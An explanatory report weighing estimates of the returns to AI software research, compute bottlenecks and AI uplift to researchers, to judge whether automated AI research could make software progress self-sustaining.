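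Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess because chess has the best data, and reads the result as weak evidence against a self-sustaining software loop. Computer vision is closer to the research that AI companies do, but its estimate, unlike the one for chess, rests on a single growth rate, which cannot show whether progress was slowing. The method also treats steady exponential growth as the typical case, so the central estimate is almost equal to the simple ratio. If that ratio were as far off for computer vision as it was for chess, the true r would be about 0.5.

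The figures also measure different kinds of efficiency. The computer vision figure is for training, the reinforcement learning figure is for the amount of practice a system needs, and neither covers how efficiently trained systems run.

### How Forethought reached a median of 1.2

In Forethought's earlier report, Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If effort grows exponentially, the total grows at the same rate, so this matches the steady-state definition. They also count a gain in capability as a doubling if it adds as much research work as doubling the number of AI researchers would.

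They start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and raise it because that estimate leaves out some kinds of progress, such as better prompting and new capabilities. Their best guess is an r of 1 to 4. They then lower this to 0.5 to 2 for a developer whose hardware has stopped growing. As a rough check, they compare the median improvement across many families of algorithms, 28% a year, with growth of about 7% a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives a ratio of 4, though they warn against relying on it.

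Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, gives each adjustment a number:

| Adjustment | Change | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
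| No larger hardware on which to find new easy improvements | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 2 converts better AI researchers into an equivalent number of extra ones. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. The conversion assumes that enough weaker researchers can do the work of a better one, which Tadepalli disputes.

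The 1.45 and the 0.75 are both judgements. The 1.45 is about techniques such as fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further, and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools.

The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of how quickly efficiency doubled in image recognition. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 9 months, while OpenAI, which held the level of performance fixed, found 16 months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to hardware growth, which kept giving researchers new model sizes to improve. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would lose that advantage.

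For the last adjustment, they assume that software can improve by ten more factors of ten before it reaches a physical limit, and that r falls evenly to zero along the way. Each factor of ten therefore lowers r by 0.17. They expect about three factors of ten by 2030, which would lower r from 1.7 to 1.2.

Only the starting value of 1.4 comes from a statistical estimate comparing research effort with progress, and the conclusion is sensitive to the judgements that follow. Without the first doubling, the same steps give an r of about 0.6. In a separate calculation, Davidson and Houlden count only improvements in the cost of running AI and get 1 to 2, but that range leaves out the reductions for fixed hardware and worsening returns.

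Their range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, runs from a third of the median of 1.2 to three times it. They assume a log-uniform distribution over this range, which gives a roughly 60% chance that r is above 1.

Progress would accelerate only slowly at their median. If doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 23% faster, as they assume, each doubling of software would take 97% as long as the one before. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling takes 76% as long, although their r of 1.4 is only slightly higher. The difference comes mostly from their λ of 1.40, at which doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The data barely constrain λ, and its 90% range for computer vision is 0.29 to 6.0.

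### Research effort is hard to count

Chan and colleagues' calculation uses estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 applied the Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the estimate for language models is the highest. But Ho and Whitfill argue that both the data and the model are too weak to settle whether software progress could sustain itself.

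Measuring research effort by counting papers or authors can miss work that crosses between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to research on images. A count of language papers leaves that research out. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out universities, where effort has probably grown more slowly.

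Counting only the fastest-growing part of the relevant research makes the estimate of r too low. The computer vision estimate includes only authors whose work is also classified as deep learning, and its simple ratio implies that their number nearly doubled each year. If the true research effort grew half as fast, r would be about 2.9.

Estimates of r that measure research effort by headcount can be biased because headcount misses changes in how much each researcher gets done. A field that expands quickly may have to hire less able people, so headcount overstates the growth in effort and r comes out too low. Better tools can cause the opposite error by letting each person do more, which headcount doesn't count as added effort, so r comes out too high. This second problem has become more serious as AI takes over programming, since headcount also leaves out the AI's work.

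### What happens when compute is left out

Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If compute has grown along with staff, an estimate based on staff alone overstates how much the added researchers contributed, because the extra chips made some of the progress possible.

Ho and Whitfill tested this with figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They put continuous growth at 0.85 a year for staff, 1.3 for spending on compute and 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency, or yearly factors of about 2.3, 3.7 and 3. To combine staff and compute into a measure of research effort, they estimated each input's weight from its share of spending, since the two should be equal in a competitive market. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which gives compute a weight of 59%. Including stock-based pay and a broader set of research costs gives about 75%,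 and they settled on two thirds for compute.

With staff alone, r is 1.1/0.85, or 1.29. With both inputs it is:

r = 1.1 / (1/3 × 0.85 + 2/3 × 1.3) ≈ 0.96

Omitting compute matters more than this suggests. If the stock of chips is fixed, AI can take over the researchers' work but cannot supply more compute for experiments, so the automation share α cannot exceed the weight of labour, which is one third. The feedback gain is then at most 0.32. An analyst who ignored compute would put it at 1.29, four times as high.

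The next table repeats the calculation for other weights.

| Weight of compute in research effort | r | Highest feedback gain with fixed chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 1/3 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| 1/2 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| 2/3 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 3/4 | 0.93 | 0.23 |

At these growth rates, a weight of about 16% is enough to bring the gain below 1. The same reasoning lowers Ho and Whitfill's paper-based estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6.

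If staff and compute had both grown at 0.85, total effort would have too, and r would be 1.29 whatever the weight of compute. It would then be impossible to tell from the growth rates which input mattered. But the highest possible gain would still depend on the weight, and at a weight of two thirds it would be 0.43. Comparing even a correct estimate of r directly with 1 can therefore be badly misleading.

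One of the two main replies from Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. In the best case, the number of useful experiments grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, even with fixed hardware. The highest gain for OpenAI's figures would then be the full r of 0.96.

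Davidson and Houlden argue instead that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown with the supply of compute, so developers can run no more of these experiments than before. If so, growth in compute did not contribute to past progress by allowing more of them, and a developer with fixed chips would lose little. The estimate from staff alone, 1.29, would then be the right measure of the gain. They therefore reduced r by only a quarter. Their own assumption that labour and compute matter equally, applied to OpenAI's growth rates, would have implied a reduction of 60%.

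The two replies conflict. If useful experiments must use as much compute as the largest training runs, a more efficient algorithm improves the model an experiment produces but does not reduce the compute the experiment needs. A defender of a high r could apply one reply to some kinds of research and the other to the rest, but could not apply both to the same experiments.

AI researchers might also need fewer large experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI could also find errors before an experiment starts, or stop the experiment once the result is clear. Whether such savings would be large enough depends on how easily labour can replace compute. The calculations above assume an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the value is lower, a fixed supply of chips would limit progress more.

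### Progress depends on what researchers measure

The estimates assume that a single number can describe how much software has improved, but researchers may make faster progress on a narrow benchmark than on a broad one.

The estimate of r for image recognition depends heavily on the measure of progress used. Replacing Epoch AI's doubling time of 9 months with OpenAI's 16 months lowers r from 1.4 to about 0.8, if effort grew at the same rate. Part of the gap may be due to the periods studied, since OpenAI's data stop in 2019 and Epoch AI's continue to 2022.

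For language models, Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of about 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Using that range in the OpenAI calculation gives an r between 0.5 and 1.4, even if the growth of staff and compute is known exactly.

The choice of fields could also bias r upwards, because researchers who study software progress may prefer fields with enough progress to measure. In the survey that Eth and Davidson cite, almost half the algorithm families had practically no improvement in efficiency over several decades. AI companies do work in one of the faster fields, but an average from successful fields may overstate how long their progress will last.

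### Progress can attract research effort

In the law of motion, more research leads to faster progress, but faster progress can also attract research. If someone discovers a technique that makes many further improvements easy, companies hire people to pursue them, and efficiency and effort rise together. A statistical fit may then overstate the effect of research, because some of the progress would have come without the new staff. If managers instead add researchers when progress stalls, the fit understates the effect, because the extra effort appears to achieve little.

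Economists usually address this problem with an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing research effort. A change in visa rules that kept some researchers away might qualify. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument for Stockfish and found none, so even their best estimate could be too high or too low.

The problem is probably worse for AI companies. ChatGPT's success helped OpenAI pay for more researchers and chips, and Ho and Whitfill's calculation uses OpenAI's growth after that success as its input. Their method divides one growth rate by another, so it cannot separate the effect of research on progress from the effect of progress on research.

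### Past returns may not last

Software can't improve without limit on a fixed set of chips, so r must eventually fall to zero. The distance to that limit is largely a guess. Davidson and Houlden compare the compute that might train the first AI able to do all AI research, 10^28 operations, with the 10^24 that a human brain may use in a lifetime of learning. They then add possible improvements on the brain, such as better teaching material. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate that the limit is 6 to 16 factors of ten away.

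If r, the returns to software research, starts at 1.2 and falls by the same amount with each tenfold improvement in software until it reaches zero, it passes 1 a sixth of the way there. Progress would speed up until r passes 1 and slow down afterwards. The returns could also worsen sooner, for example if further improvements required experiments too large for the available chips.

Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the Jones model still applies when research effort grows very quickly. Economists developed it for economies in which inputs grow a few percent a year, but automation could increase research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Real researchers have to wait for experiments and often need one result before they can look for the next.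 The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits how much extra researchers can add, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

Eth and Davidson defend a roughly constant r by pointing to transistors and solar panels. The cost of each has fallen by a similar percentage with every doubling of total production, while production grew by several orders of magnitude. This is evidence that simple power laws can hold for a long time. It is less relevant to sudden changes in research effort, since production of both grew over decades, and Eth and Davidson call the evidence indirect.

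### What an r above 1 would say about progress now

While people still do part of the research, self-sustaining software progress requires a high enough automation share as well as an r above 1. The share has to exceed 83% if r is 1.2, 53% if r is 1.9, and 28% if r is 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range. Researchers estimate r mostly from human work, so a high value is compatible with AI contributing nothing to research today.

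AI's help can be large even when r is below 1, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still greatly amplify growth in outside inputs.

Cunningham and colleagues did not first estimate r when they made their rough 2026 estimate that the loop is still below the threshold. They asked how much research productivity rises when models gain one point on the ECI. On their figures, the loop sustains itself if each point raises productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a rise of about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. Dividing 9 by 15 gives a feedback gain of roughly 0.6, which corresponds to an automation share of about 43% if r is 1.4.

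Chan and colleagues (2026) rely on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r. They call on companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. These reports would replace the guess, based on OpenAI's 2024 budget, that had a large effect on the calculation above.

Until better data arrive, the uncertainty about r also limits what an evaluator can conclude from a company's inputs. Suppose the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency doubled from 1.1 to 2.2 a year, while added staff and chips raised the growth rate of research effort by 0.5. With an r of 0.8, the added staff and chips would eventually account for 36% of the increase in the pace of progress. With an r of 1.9, they would account for 86%, leaving much less to attribute to AI's help.

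## How far software progress depends on computing power

Estimates of r attribute all the growth in algorithmic efficiency to research, but more computing power may have produced part of it. Some improvements save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, so a developer's measured efficiency can rise when it buys more chips, even if its researchers discover nothing. More chips also allow more experiments, so researchers may find improvements faster.

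### Improvements that pay off at large scale

Epoch AI's 2024 study found that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the inventions behind that gain. They took a small Transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. After each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well.

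No single component made a large difference. Better normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 1.87. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network during training, cut it by 1.67, and a better way to represent word order cut it by 1.44. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, they would make a modern Transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9. Published estimates for better data and other changes that Gundlach and colleagues did not test raise the total to about 76, which is still 290 times too small to account for the overall gain in efficiency.

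Most of the missing gain appears only in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each type. Ten times the compute removed about 19% of a Transformer's avoidable prediction error but only 14% of an LSTM's, so LSTMs fall further behind as models grow. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach the same accuracy, rising to 29 times as the required accuracy increased. Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352.

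Correcting how developers sized their models had a similar effect. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that model size and data should grow equally fast. The mistake wasted little compute in models of moderate size but more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting it reduced the compute needed at 2023 scales by a factor of 3.7, assuming developers had followed the 2020 advice.

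The estimated total gain is 3,360-fold, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. For a training run of only 10^16 operations, the gain over the decade was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips under Moore's law over the same length of time.

The size of the effect is very uncertain because the experiments used up to roughly 10^17 operations, and the 2023 figure is an extrapolation to 10^22. If the difference between the two slopes were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, respectively. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated to 10^23 operations and estimated a gain of more than 20,000-fold. But the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried, so the evidence that scale mattered is stronger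 than the evidence for how much it mattered.

### What this does to effective compute

The formula for effective compute, A × T, treats algorithmic efficiency as the same at every level of training compute. Suppose instead that each 1% increase in training compute raises A by s%, even when the algorithm stays the same. Then:

growth of effective compute = (1 + s) × growth of training compute + growth of A at fixed compute

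Only the last term requires anyone to improve the software.

In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a developer trains the same kind of modern Transformer each year with more compute. If compute grows at the historical rate of 4.1× a year, the model's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises 63% a year, which makes s about 0.35. Under the original identity, about a quarter of the growth in effective compute then counts as software progress, although the software never changed. The model has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each word. It is always twice as efficient as a Transformer without this design, so the growth rate of A is zero against that baseline.

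The switch from LSTMs can't distort a comparison between two recent models, since both are Transformers. A Transformer with 2017-style components improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one. But newer methods could still distort the comparison. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with scale. One found a 7-fold advantage at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold advantage at 10^20, both well above the constant factor of two that Gundlach and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning may also work better in large models, because small models succeed too rarely for training to have much to reward. Nobody has measured how strongly that effect depends on compute.

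Scale dependence alone does not make progress accelerate. If training compute grows at a steady rate and s is constant, the first term of the formula is constant too. Effective compute then grows faster only if developers scale up compute faster, adopt a method with a higher s, or find improvements at fixed compute more quickly. AI assistance could cause either of the last two, but a large jump in measured efficiency doesn't necessarily mean that researchers made many discoveries.

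Forethought uses the earlier version of the Gundlach results to estimate how much slower progress would have been if training runs had not grown. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did, but only every 13 months in training runs fixed at 10^18 operations. Most of the gain in the fixed-size runs came from one change, the switch to Transformers, so a developer that already had Transformers and never enlarged its training runs would have gained much less.

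### How fast software improves each year

Published estimates of software progress run from about 1.6× to 20× a year. The 3× in Epoch AI's 2024 study is a common reference point, though a recalculation with newer data gives a range of 1.5× to 64×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates gains of 4× and 5× a year for two families of Llama models, and assumes the gain is the same at every scale because the data are too sparse to test this. Aaron Scher looked for the model that reached each benchmark score with the least compute, and found that the compute required fell by a median of 16× a year.

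At the low end, Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) combined model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models from these combinations, using at most 10^19 operations each, and tested them on fairly easy benchmarks.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, benchmark scores, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
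| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small models | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores, two Llama families | 4–5× | 1–10× |
| Scher | Least compute to reach a given benchmark score | 16–20× | 2–200× |
| Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | All training, including work after the main training run | 10× | 2–50× |

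The narrow ranges at the top reflect only the errors each study tried to measure. For example, the range for Gundlach and colleagues comes from varying the slopes by 25%. It leaves out data and everything invented after 2023.

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Scher's figure describes how quickly a later developer can catch up with an existing model. Catching up is easier because the developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the larger model's training compute. But a developer cannot use distillation in this way to surpass the best existing model.

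*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds a similar contrast. The compute needed to reach modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000-fold over the period the paper covers. At the frontier, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic advances shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Such large differences are a problem for methods that assume all developers are equally efficient at any given time. Ho reports Whitfill's criticism that this assumption could have made the 2024 estimate up to nine times too high.

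Better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms. In Patel and Han's experiments, newer datasets cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 15, much less than the product of the two, 44. These figures may not apply to frontier models, because small models benefit most from carefully selected data. Large models can learn from almost everything, and Forethought cites a study in which unfiltered data worked best when there was enough compute. Patel and Han also point out that newer designs often make large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, and that a measure of compute savings misses this benefit.

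A company's own figures can introduce another error. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical developer that gets 60% of the theoretical speed from its chips. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite the software and bring the figure back to 60%. The company may record a 1.5-fold software gain, but an outsider who estimates compute from the number of chips will already have counted that gain as hardware. The essay puts all gains from better core algorithms since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, at about 10-fold, or 30% a year.

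Ho doubts that scale can explain all software progress. Capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data is a more likely reason. Software progress of 10× a year would raise estimates of r, but a large share of progress that depends on scale would lower them. Epoch AI's review leaves the net effect open.

### When research labour outruns compute

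Even improvements that work at every scale may take large amounts of compute to find. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace experiment compute. Economists often use a formula in which σ stays constant:

E = [γX^ρ + (1−γ)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

E is research effort, X is experiment compute, and N is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes X^γ × N^(1−γ), the version used in the earlier calculation of OpenAI's returns to research.

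Suppose labour and compute both start at 1 with equal weights, and AI raises labour tenfold while compute stays fixed. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1, so research effort is 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. With σ at 1, research effort is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. With σ at 2, ρ is 0.5, and research effort is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3. The differences become much larger as labour keeps growing.

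| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 100× | 1.98× | 10× | 30× |
| 1,000× | 2.00× | 32× | 266× |
| Upper limit | 2× | none | none |

With σ at 0.5, the first tenfold increase in labour gives most of the gain that any increase could. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the share that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI, more labour can multiply output by at most 1.5.

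The strength of the feedback loop also changes as labour grows. Suppose AI does all the research labour and r is 1.4. At the start, labour has half the weight in research effort, so the feedback gain is 0.7 for all three values of σ. After the tenfold increase in labour, the gain falls to 0.13 if σ is 0.5, because more labour then adds little. It stays at 0.7 if σ is 1 and rises to 1.06 if σ is 2, just above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

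Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the general conditions under which software progress can sustain an acceleration when a developer's AI can do all the labour but its chips are fixed. If σ is above 1, it is enough for r to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times the weight of labour must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

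A σ below 1 still allows a large temporary speed-up. With equal weights and fixed compute, research effort can grow by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)). That is about 5 for a σ of 0.7, 32 for 0.83 and roughly 1,000 for 0.91. Cotra estimates that software progress at Anthropic became 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If compute had stayed fixed and progress rises in proportion to research effort, AI labour alone could explain this only with a σ of at least 0.57 to 0.61, so a σ of 0.5 would be too low.

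### Opposite results from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Suppose compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute will then buy much more compute per researcher, while a company that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix. If companies minimise their costs, the relationship is:

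ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The estimate of σ, based on 27 yearly observations of headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and compute, was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a company would use six times as much compute per employee if the relative price of compute halved. Compute and labour would be easy to substitute for each other, so a large supply of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

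In another version, Whitfill and Wu assumed that researchers have to test ideas in models nearly as large as the best ones. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its leading models. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also increases.

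The two results differ because they use different prices. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. One result uses the price of a single calculation, which fell sharply relative to wages, so companies seem to have been replacing researchers with cheaper compute. The other uses the price of one large experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew faster than calculations became cheaper. Since companies spent a larger share on compute even as experiments became more expensive, they probably can't replace those experiments with more researchers.

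Neither estimate is reliable. If the version with a σ of 2.58 were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but it did. Experiments may also have become cheaper than the rental price of chips indicates. If better algorithms reduced the compute each experiment needed, the true σ is lower than 2.58, though still above 1.

The estimate near zero has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant. It also puts almost the same quantity on both sides of the equation, which helps explain the close fit. Epoch AI estimates that only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which implies a very different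 ratio. Using the wrong ratio would not distort the estimate if the true ratio had stayed constant since 2014, but nobody knows whether it did.

Neither result changed sign in several checks, including one that left out 2024 in case AI had already begun to help with research. The checks cannot show which version describes research better, because that depends on whether experiments have to get larger as the leading models do.

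### Ways around a shortage of experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. Economists have estimated a σ of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American factories. If that value held for AI research, unlimited AI labour could speed it up only roughly fivefold. Forethought finds a limit below tenfold implausible, because a developer with unlimited labour could improve every experiment and optimise all its software, while a factory has few comparable options.

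This argument replaces a guess about σ with a guess about the highest possible speed, but it does show why factory data are a poor guide. In those data, the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas AI could raise research labour by several orders of magnitude. The factory estimates also count additional workers but not more capable ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. Companies also reorganise their work over time to use whatever they have in abundance, and estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods.

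Small experiments are the most direct way around the limit, if their results carry over to large models. Whether they do is a central question in the debate, according to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. The Transformer is an encouraging case. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly eight times as efficient as an LSTM in training runs of about 10^15 operations, so researchers with very little compute could have recognised it as an improvement, even though most of its value appeared later.

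Experiments on small models can mislead developers. The 2020 advice on model size was based partly on models that were too small, and developers may have wasted compute for two years before larger experiments revealed the mistake. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that worked in small models and failed in large ones. Some methods may also make small models worse but large models better, and a developer that tests everything at small scale would reject them.

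Forethought has another reply to those who think researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world could run considerably fewer of these experiments. If they were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it did not. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues weaken this reply, because larger training runs would have kept measured efficiency rising even if researchers were making fewer discoveries.

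Scale-dependent improvements also limit software progress, because a developer needs a large training run to benefit from them, however many small experiments it runs. But they do not clearly rule out an explosion. Forethought suggests that larger training runs make new kinds of improvement possible, so a developer that automates its research at 10^32 operations might find many that do not exist at 10^27. The past rate of discovery would then be a poor guide to the future rate, which could be higher or lower.

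The two sides' forecasts differ less than their arguments do. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, expects strong compute bottlenecks but still gives about a 15% chance of software progress of that size in a year.

### If software progress follows compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the bottleneck to its limit. In their main model, experiment compute is the only input to software research, so neither human nor AI labour has any effect on its pace. Algorithmic efficiency then settles at a growth rate of r times the growth of experiment compute. If experiment compute and training compute both grow at a rate g, METR's time horizon grows as follows:

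growth of time horizon = b × (1 + r) × g

Here b is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. If b is constant, halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of the horizon. The model excludes self-sustaining software progress by assumption.

To check whether b is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in the same family share nearly all their algorithms and differ mainly in training compute. Across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, with similar slopes in both families. The estimate of b is 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Comparing this with the actual growth of time horizons gives software progress of 3.5× a year,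 with a range of 2× to 37×. Many of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmark scores.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, a model with a 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the one-month horizon comes seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth has slowed.

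The largest Llama and Qwen models did slightly worse than a straight line predicts, and allowing for this lengthens the forecast delay in reaching a one-week time horizon from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If their number keeps growing as before, halving compute growth reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

The comparison within model families shows that larger training runs lengthen time horizons, but it cannot show that software progress depends on experiment compute, because the algorithms within each family barely change. The model assumes this dependence only because it is plausible. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, but so did other inputs, such as research staff, so the same data would also fit a model in which labour mattered more.

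Later data also fit the model poorly. The forecast starts from a doubling time of seven months, but METR's updated figure for AI models released since 2024 is less than half that. Growth in training compute did not speed up to match. Either experiment compute grew much faster than training compute, or something the model leaves out sped up progress, such as the new training methods for reasoning models or AI's help with research. It is therefore important to find out from any developer whose progress accelerates how fast its experiment compute is growing.

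If a developer could no longer add chips, how quickly its software progress slowed would depend on how that progress relies on compute. Gains from scale would end as soon as training runs stopped growing. Discoveries would decline more gradually. The same chips could still run as many experiments of a given size each year, but the remaining improvements would become harder to find.

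## How much AI speeds up AI researchers

Even with a fixed number of chips, a developer can do more research if AI makes its staff more productive. Published figures for this effect range from no measurable gain to a factor of 17, mostly because they measure different things. An engineer who writes far more code may finish only slightly more research, and that research may speed up progress by even less.

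### From code written to faster progress

People often confuse five measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. The amount of code written is the simplest to measure, since a company can count lines. Speed on single tasks compares how long a job takes with and without AI. The value of a researcher's output covers all of that person's work, including the parts AI doesn't help with. Labour uplift extends this to the whole research staff, and the speed-up in AI progress also depends on chips.

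Ryan Greenblatt defines labour uplift in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026). If a company's labour uplift is X, it would be equally happy keeping its AI tools or losing them all but having its employees do everything, from meetings to coding, X times as fast. Hiring X times as many people would help much less. AI's share of the work is also a poor measure of uplift, because a company where AI writes 90% of the code has not become ten times as productive.

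Suppose that engineers at an AI company write eight times as much code as before and still spend half their time on it.

| Quantity | Factor | Assumption behind the step |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | 8× | |
| Speed on coding tasks | 4× | AI uses twice as many lines for the same function |
| Value of an engineer's output | 2× | Coding is half the job and the rest is no faster: 4^0.5 |
| Labour uplift | 1.55× | Other research staff gain 1.2× and matter equally: (2 × 1.2)^0.5 |
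| Pace of software research | 1.27× | Experiment compute stays the same: 1.55^0.55 |
| Progress speed-up | 1.18× | Two thirds of progress comes from software: 2/3 × 1.27 + 1/3 |

The last two steps use Greenblatt's estimates, and the other figures are illustrative. If the extra code contained no padding and everyone gained as much as the engineers, the labour uplift would be 2.83 and progress would be about 1.5 times as fast.

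The exponent of 0.55, which measures how much software research depends on labour rather than experiment compute, is a guess. At that value, a fourfold uplift makes progress 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make progress 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast. Doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 5.3 with an exponent of 0.55, 21 with 0.3, and 3.7 with 0.7. Cotra instead infers an uplift of roughly ten from faster progress at Anthropic.

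### Randomised trials

The strongest evidence comes from randomized trials. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

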